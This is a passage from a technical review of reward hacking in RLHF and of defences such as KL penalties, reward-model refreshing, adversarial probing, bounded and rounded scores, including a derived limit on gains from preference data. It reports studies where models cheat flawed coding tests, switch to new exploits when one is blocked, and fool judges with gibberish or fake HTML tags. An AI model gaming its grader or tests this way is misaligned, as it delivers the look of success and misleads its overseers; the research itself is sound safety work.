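Wolf and colleagues measured gold scores and KL divergence, and compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores. They didn't test what any policy retained about an earlier reward model. A failure to recover is weak evidence of retained knowledge, because Wolf and colleagues' own explanation is simpler: long training had made the policy's answers less varied. If a policy writes nearly the same answer every time, there are almost no differences for a better reward model to score, so the policy can't recover through further training.

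Whether refreshing the reward model resets the policy depends mostly on where the next round of training starts. Restarting from the reference policy discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds. Continuing from the latest policy keeps it, except for what the new training overwrites, and interpolating between the two policies keeps part of it. The KL penalty in these experiments would not have removed much, since β was only 0.0001.

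A restarted policy can still learn from earlier rounds indirectly. The pooled comparisons include responses that earlier policies wrote and raters rejected, so the new reward model gives the old exploits low scores. The new policy learns this only if it samples similar responses. It also trains against a more accurate model of the raters' preferences than earlier policies did, because those policies' errors led to the corrections. This is a drawback of refreshing, even with a full restart, for anyone who wants the policy to stay ignorant of its raters, as Kumar and Garrabrant might.

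The closest evidence on a policy that continues training after its reward has been corrected comes from coding. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that left three ways to cheat. The models saw the problem statements but not the tests or a list of the tests' flaws. At successive checkpoints, the researchers showed the model a fixed solution and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the answers. The model's ability to explain the gap between passing the tests and solving the problem grew before it began to cheat regularly.

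The researchers then switched the reward to a complete set of tests partway through training. The model mostly stopped cheating, but it could still explain the flaws in the old tests when asked, and it quickly resumed cheating when the flawed tests came back. In separate runs, the researchers blocked particular exploits, and the models switched to others that still earned reward.

So correcting a reward can suppress a behaviour without removing the knowledge behind it. This finding may not fully carry over to learned reward models, because a test suite has clear-cut loopholes that a model can describe, and the model may have known about such tricks from pretraining. A learned reward model's bias toward bulleted lists may never become explicit knowledge in the policy. But the result gives no reason to think that a refresh alone would make a policy forget what it has learned if it continues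 training.

### The price of starting over

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a periodic version of RLHF that collects 25,600 comparisons, retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far, and repeats. Because each round reuses the earlier data, eight rounds involve training on 36 rounds' worth of data instead of 8. Shorter periods give better policies but need more restarts, so Asghari and colleagues think the method requires too much computation. Wolf and colleagues add that a policy that always returns to the same starting point can't build on earlier progress.

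Asghari and colleagues' alternative updates the reward model and the policy a little after each batch of 64 comparisons, without ever restarting. With earlier methods of this kind, the policy improved for a while and then got much worse. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this collapse. The best version also selected which responses to compare. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and raters compared the pair on which 100 small variants of the reward model disagreed most. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and a larger model simulating the raters, fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000.

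This arrangement is about the worst for keeping a policy ignorant of its reward model, however much it improves the answers. The policy keeps everything it learned from earlier updates, and its KL penalty pulls it towards a moving average of its own recent weights, so no fixed reference draws it back. The system also asks people the questions where its predictions of their preferences are most uncertain. The labels contain at most 20,000 bits instead of 200,000, yet the policy satisfies the simulated raters equally well. A cap on the number of human labels would therefore protect the raters much less than the count suggests.

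### Do the new errors replace the old ones?

Even a fresh policy with a corrected reward model can find new errors. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to patients in counselling conversations, with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. By the end of the run, about 60% of replies opened with "Okay", and many ended with a question that offered two options. The researchers turned the exploits they found into about 15,000 new training pairs, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and retrained the reward model. They then trained a new policy with it. As in the first run, the quality of the replies rose and then fell, but most of the exploits were different.

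Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test pairs, which rose from 78.48% to 78.61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not have known that the model's exploitable errors had changed. The new pairs were not a full refresh, because a language model identified the exploits and no psychologist judged the pairs. Fresh human judgements might have corrected more errors. Still, the result is consistent with a reward model that has many errors, of which any one policy finds a few.

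Old exploits can also survive in a new form. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated institutions, such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, in which a model looks for loopholes and patches then close them. New loopholes accumulated over 100 rounds. Later outputs often reused the same trick while seeming to comply better with the patch's wording. Retraining a reward model on examples of an exploit could fail in the same way if the reward model learned to recognise the wording of the examples but not what they had in common.

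Baldo and colleagues' remedy keeps the reward model and corrects its scores during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and can write one new penalty for a suspicious habit. A smaller model checks every response against the current list and deducts half a point for each match. On a counselling benchmark, the final policy scored 3.80, compared with 3.37 for a policy trained on the reward model alone. It also did better in creative writing.

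The penalties come too late to prevent exploration because, as Baldo and colleagues acknowledge, their method can detect only what the policy already does. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew just as fast as before until a penalty targeted the habit. The method also drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it. If a policy keeps the knowledge behind a suppressed habit, as the coding models did, the habit could return once its penalty is gone, though Baldo and colleagues don't report whether it did.

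### A reward model that changes at every step

Several methods from 2026 update the reward model continuously without new human feedback. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a component to the reward model that predicts the average score for each prompt. Before the policy's next update, the reward model trains on responses that scored well above the prediction as positive examples and those that scored well below it as negative ones. The reward model's average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained with the improved reward model won more comparisons.

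The method updates this reward model without new judgements from the trainers. That is good for their privacy, but it limits which errors the method can correct. *The Flip Side of RLHF* correctly presents the policy as a source of hard examples for the reward model, but the reward model grades those examples itself. If an exploit scores above average, the method labels it a positive example and may reinforce the error.

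Continuously updating the reward model can fail. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with a reward model that was updated during the run. With simple updates, the reward model's accuracy soon fell almost to chance, and the policy did worse than one trained on a frozen reward model. Balancing the updates fixed this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the policy and the reward model may also settle together on a new form of exploitation that is harder to detect. *CoRe* (2026) applies continuous updating to video generation, refitting the reward model on the generator's latest output because a fixed one kept giving higher scores as the images got worse.

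Refreshing the reward model during training makes it harder to reconstruct from the policy. Suppose each update multiplies a response's probability by e raised to a small multiple of its current score. The final log-ratio to the starting policy is then proportional to the response's average score over the run. If the reward model overrated response C by 2 points for the first fifth of training and scored it correctly afterwards, an observer would infer from this average that C was overrated by 0.4 points. Older errors shrink as training continues but don't disappear, and the observer can't recover any single version of the reward model from the final policy. The calculation assumes that every response gets this ideal update, which sampled training only approximates.

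*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model. The same response can then get different scores depending on which policy generated it, so someone with only the text and the reward model couldn't reproduce the score.

### Probing with a model that nobody keeps

The policy that searches the reward model for errors need not be the one people will use. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate adversarial policy to do this. It earns a high reward for responses that the target reward model scores above the ordinary model's average but a second reward model scores very low. The researchers keep the responses on which the two reward models' scores differ most and pair each with a decent ordinary answer, labeled as the preferred one. They add about 1,000 of these pairs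 to the original data and retrain the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Human judges confirmed that the adversarial response found by the search was worse in 100% of the sampled pairs for one leading reward model, 83% for another and 79% for a third with 340 billion parameters. The first model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. For comparison, responses from ordinary policies trained well past their best point succeeded as attacks only 18% to 24% of the time.

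In that comparison, a policy overoptimised in ordinary training had missed most of the reward-model errors that a deliberate search could find, and its answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Overoptimisation is therefore evidence that a policy has found some errors, but not that it has found most of them.

Policies trained on the hardened reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF, but their best performance rose only slightly. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse. As with any ensemble, the search can't reveal an error that both reward models share.

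This division of labour can help keep the policy that people will use ignorant of the reward model's errors. The adversarial policy learns where the reward model is wrong, the developer deletes that policy, and the one people will use starts from a model that never took part in the search. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement. An attacking model probes a frozen reward model while a second network learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's activations. A fresh policy then trains with lower rewards for whatever that network flags. This worked better than retraining the reward model on the attacker's examples, which the paper calls a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. The paper also reports that an attacker trained only to game coding tests became more sycophantic,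 which is a good reason not to reuse its weights.

None of these researchers tested whether the final policy had learned less about its reward model than an ordinary policy does. It probably learned less about the errors that the search removed. But as with constraints, the extra stability encourages longer runs, in which the reward model scores more of the policy's responses. Publishing the collected exploits is also risky, since a later model could learn them from the list, as the audited model did from its documents.

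## What do these limits cost in task performance?

A KL budget rules out good changes to the policy along with bad ones. How much performance this loses depends partly on how many comparisons the raters made, since a long search helps little when few comparisons guide it. Gao and colleagues measured how the gold score varies with KL divergence but found no clean rule for the amount of preference data, which Aouad and colleagues derived in September 2026.

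### The square-root law

Their model reduces training to a choice among n possible responses. The true reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any prompt, each response is relevant with probability p. Raters compare M pairs, which the developer picks without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come. The reference policy chooses among the relevant responses without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Let Δ be its gain, the amount by which its average true reward exceeds μ. Then

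$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The K part follows from a standard inequality. For any quantity f and any distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Let P come from the trained policy and Q from the reference policy, and let f be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, for some positive t. Because the reference policy ignores reward, its reward is an ordinary normal draw, and the average of e^f is at most e^{t²σ²/2}. Dividing the inequality by t gives

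$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The M part depends on how many responses the raters saw. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, whose expected reward is still μ. The policy can therefore gain no more than the best relevant response in the data would give it. Let Z be the amount by which that response's reward exceeds μ, or zero if it doesn't. Since e^{tZ} is at most 1 plus the sum of e^{t(reward − μ)} over the relevant responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM)e^{t²σ²/2}. The same steps as before then give a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This limit applies however the developer fits the reward model, and even if the raters never make a mistake.

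A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2σ, and 8 nats at most 4σ. If the budget K is the smaller of the two limits, halving it lowers the ceiling by about 29%. With M = 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, log(1 + 2pM) is 7.6 nats, so the gain cannot exceed 3.9σ, whatever the budget. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that ceiling only to 4.45σ.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come fairly close to the bound. If the raters compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, the best achievable gain grows roughly as σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both terms are large. In the example, √(2M) is 447 and log(p√(2M)) is 1.5 nats. From the theory, we can therefore say only that extra budget stops helping somewhere between about 1.5 and 7.6 nats.

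The law doesn't predict that the gold score will fall. If each response's proxy score equaled its expected true reward given the comparisons, a policy that raised the average proxy score would raise the average gold score by the same amount, at any K. Trained reward models don't meet this condition, so a budget beyond the useful range can lower the gold score as well as fail to raise it.

### How well the law fits

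To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300,000 pairs of responses, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (8 nats), and recorded the highest gold score each reward model reached.

With clean labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in those peaks. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in M explained only 57%. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, the curve still explained about 95% to 96%.

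This is strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M without the square root fitted almost as well with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy instead of training a policy, and they left tests with human raters to later work.

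K also caps how many nats of information a response can carry, on average, about which reward model the developer used. Below about log(pM), a developer therefore trades performance for secrecy. Cutting K from 8 nats to 2 lowers the cap on information by three quarters and the ceiling on the gain by half. Above that point, a larger K lets each response reveal more about the proxy without raising the ceiling on the gain. This is an inference from two upper bounds, since Aouad and colleagues don't discuss secrecy. It suggests that a developer who cares about secrecy has no reason to set K above log(1 + 2pM). Nobody can measure p exactly for real prompts, but a tenfold error in p changes that limit by only about 2.3 nats.

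### Why reasoning models often train without a KL penalty

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they train largely on problems whose answers a program can check. Many recipes for training them omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, drops it on the grounds that a reasoning model can diverge far from its starting point anyway. DAPO also avoids reward models, because policies tend to exploit them, and instead gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. According to Lambert, reasoning runs also grew longer and their rewards were less prone to overoptimisation, so developers removed the penalty to let models explore further.

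*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce a leading reasoning model, reports that the KL penalty limited the growth of response length in one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero. It also lists two recipes, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still produced substantial improvements.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows that a KL penalty can limit performance. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one stage with β = 0.001, then ran the second stage twice, once with the same penalty and once without it. With the penalty, the KL divergence dropped quickly towards zero and the score on competition mathematics stalled. The penalty was apparently undoing some of the first stage's progress, and the team set β to zero for its released models. Even a small penalty can be too strong. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient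 Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), β = 0.0001 gave better results than 0.001.

Removing the KL penalty altogether doesn't always work. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without a penalty easily collapsed, and a penalty coefficient (β) of only 0.0001 prevented this. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma model to write database queries and compared no penalty with one that shrank from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero after 80 updates. The shrinking penalty gave 2.09% better accuracy.

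### Checked answers and learned scores

The best comparison of the two kinds of reward comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which trained the same models on the same school mathematics problems with different graders. One grader was a program. The other was a small language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems the policy solved:

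| Training | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | Model judge, 0.5B policy | Model judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When the program did the grading, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by about eight points and barely affected the larger one's. When the judge did the grading, the larger policy ended up far worse than before training if nothing restrained it. Unrestrained policies learned to confuse the judge by writing extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. So the same penalty can hurt or help performance, depending on how easily the policy can fool its grader.

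The gradient penalty did best in all four columns. It penalizes the squared length of the training gradient, which steers the policy towards solutions where small changes in its parameters barely affect the score. The rationale is that a reward model's errors tend to be narrow peaks. This penalty doesn't limit KL divergence, so it doesn't cap how often the policy gives rare responses, and it could favour an error that is broad and flat.

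Results were similar with learned reward models. On general instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 20.6% of the time before reinforcement learning, 21.7% after training without a penalty, 27.6% with a KL penalty and 29.2% with the gradient penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* lists worse RLHF performance as one drawback of the KL penalty, but here training with the KL penalty clearly worked better than training without a penalty.

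The success of reasoning models trained without a KL penalty is therefore weak evidence that RLHF can do without one. From a program that checks answers against a key, a policy can learn only which answers are correct, but from a reward model it can also learn the raters' preferences and the model's mistakes. If a single run uses both kinds of reward, removing the penalty for math tasks also removes it for tasks scored by the reward model, unless the developer sets the penalty coefficient β separately for each task.

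Program-checked rewards can have loopholes too, and a KL penalty may not close them. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a policy learned to write code for a number puzzle, first by imitating human examples and then by training on a program-checked reward. It exploited a loophole more than 96% of the time at every penalty weight β tested, from 0 to 0.01. A method that kept using the human examples throughout training cut the rate to 1%. According to the paper, the penalty falls short because it applies to each token, while the properties people care about usually belong to the whole response.

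### What reference resets add

Some training methods keep the penalty but change the reference policy during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, and a policy that changes too fast under that reward can learn to end its reasoning too soon and forget how to reason. The method therefore resets the reference policy, which keeps each step small without keeping the policy close to its starting point.

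Resets can help a lot with learned rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, on summaries of Reddit posts, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy's rate fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. On general instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary penalty at one model size and worse at two. They also need many more training steps, so the reward model scores more responses, and each reset loosens the limit on how often the policy can produce rare responses.

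### Diversity and forgetting

Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time, solves it with a diagram 30% of the time, and fails the other 10%. If every correct answer earns the same reward, the KL-penalised optimum raises the probability of both methods by the same factor, so algebra stays twice as common as diagrams. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) makes this point in general form. Without a penalty, any mix of the two methods earns full reward, and the mix the policy learns depends on the course of training. The policy starts out sampling algebra twice as often, so algebra gets more reinforcement and becomes even more common relative to diagrams. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the unpenalised policy ends up with only the valid strategies that were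 most probable at the start.

The diversity of a policy's answers often falls even with a KL penalty. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) attributes this to the reward term, which dominates the gradient when the penalty coefficient β is small and pushes the policy towards a few successful answers, even though the optimal policy would keep many.

Results differ on how much the penalty helps. In *ReToolSQL*, the entropy of the policy's choices, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the shrinking penalty and to 0.10 without one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also found that a penalty preserves diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy, and argues that this is worthwhile only if the starting model is reasonably capable. But *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that the chance of solving a problem in at least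 one of several attempts fell both with the usual penalty and without any. The strength of the penalty and the quality of the starting model may explain some of the difference.

Without the KL penalty, a policy can move further from its reference model, but it may also give nearly the same answer every time. It would then explore very little of the reward model, however many responses it generates. Dropping the penalty could therefore widen coverage early in a run and narrow it later, though none of these studies counted the kinds of response the reward model scored.

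One remedy is to reverse the KL divergence so that it averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. The penalty is then large if the policy stops giving responses that the reference often gives. *The Choice of Divergence* found that this version produced several styles of solution where the usual version produced only one. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) favours it because it lets a policy explore high-reward responses that the reference rarely gives. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it only among correct responses, which preserves their mix without restricting how often the policy is correct.

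The reversed penalty is worse than the usual one at limiting probing. The earlier 1% probe, with a reference probability of one in a billion, has a divergence of 0.15 nats in the usual direction but only 0.01 nats in the reverse direction.

A KL limit can also preserve older abilities. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that compared several kinds of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, correlated strongly with how much the model forgot its old tasks (R² = 0.96). *APO* (2025) found a similar trade-off in models that handle images and text. Without a KL penalty, reasoning improved faster at first but later deteriorated. Adding the penalty made the gains in reasoning smaller, but the model did consistently better on general benchmarks. A developer who measures only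 the new task will therefore overstate how much a KL limit reduces performance.

### Limits on the score itself

A developer can also withhold information before it reaches the policy, by changing the scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) argues that very large scores can lose their connection to quality, and replaces each score with

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}}=\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

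where σ is now the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and r_ref is the score of a reference response. The result lies between 0 and 1, and equals the probability that the reward model would prefer the policy's response to the reference one.

A sigmoid turns a lead of 3 points into 0.953 and a lead of 5 into 0.993. The last two points add only 0.04, so the policy gains little from reaching extreme scores. Bounding the scores also restores the limit on how much the policy can raise the probability of a rare response. At β = 0.1, raw scores that span ten points allow an increase by a factor of e^100, while bounded scores allow at most e^10, or about 22,000.

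Bounding the scores preserves their order, so it hides less information than it seems to. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also undo the compression. An outsider who recovered the bounded scores could invert the formula to get the original ones, but a given error in a bounded score would produce an error about 38 times as large at a lead of 5 as at a lead of zero. These points follow from the formulas.

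Rounding reward scores completely removes some of the differences between them. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that many reward models are oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good responses. Its method scores each response repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, then uses the results to sort responses into clusters that share a score. Policies trained on these coarser scores exploited the reward model less and performed better than policies trained on the original scores. The paper also proves that suitable clusters can reduce oversensitivity while losing little of the reward model's ability to tell good responses from bad ones.

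Suppose two responses score 1.6 and 1.9, and rounding turns both into 2. The optimal policy raises the probability of both by the same factor, so even someone with the weights of the policy and the reference can't tell which one the reward model preferred. With a KL penalty alone, that difference can be recovered at any β. But rounding doesn't guarantee secrecy. With four levels, a million scores can carry 2 million bits, 20 times as many as 100,000 binary labels can. And if many similar responses score near a rounding boundary, the share on each side reveals differences smaller than the rounding step.

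A pass-or-fail score removes the most information. Suppose that scores are normally distributed and perfectly accurate, and that the KL budget is 2 nats. With full scores, the policy can gain 2 standard deviations. If the pass mark admits the top 13.5% of the reference policy's responses, a policy that always passes uses the whole budget and gains 1.61. The best pass mark raises this to only about 1.68, so the policy loses at least 16% of the possible gain. With an inaccurate reward model, the loss would be smaller and could become a benefit, because some of the score differences that the pass mark removes would be errors.

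### The defences compared

The losses in task performance below come from different models, tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The two middle columns are partly inferred from how each method works.

| Defence | What it restricts | What it leaves open | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or budget | How common rare responses become, and what each response reveals | Occasional probes, and scores readable from the weights | Up to 8 points on program-checked mathematics; a gain with a model judge |
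| Reference resets | Movement within each round | Total movement over many rounds | From 16 points better to 4 points worse than a fixed reference, with more training steps |
| Gradient penalty | Narrow peaks in the score | Broad errors and distant responses | No loss of accuracy in the mathematics tests |
| Ensemble | Reward for one member's errors | Errors that all members share | No notable loss with a small KL penalty in Coste and colleagues' tests, but several reward models to run |
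| Uncertainty penalty | Repeated use of unfamiliar responses | First probes and shared errors | Better gold scores in Zhai and colleagues' tests, with some excess caution |
| Early stopping | The number of scores, and responses that appear late | Whatever the policy does early | 10% to 44% of true reward on average, under Karwowski and colleagues' cautious rule in small problems |
| Score threshold | The average score | High scores on individual responses, and continued scoring | Better results than PPO for GPT-2, but regular evaluation to set thresholds |
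| Behaviour-supported optimisation | Unfamiliar tokens | Familiar errors, and ordinary words in strange combinations | No loss in Dai and colleagues' tests |
| Refreshing | How long an error earns reward | New errors, and more information about the raters | New labels; with full restarts, 36 rounds' worth of training data over eight rounds |
| Separate adversarial policy | Errors that a deliberate search finds | Errors that both reward models share | Three times the computing time in Bukharin and colleagues' tests |
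| Bounded scores | The size of extreme rewards | The order of the scores | No separate figure for the cost of bounding |
| Rounded scores | Differences within a level | Differences between levels | Better policies in *Discretizing Reward Models* |
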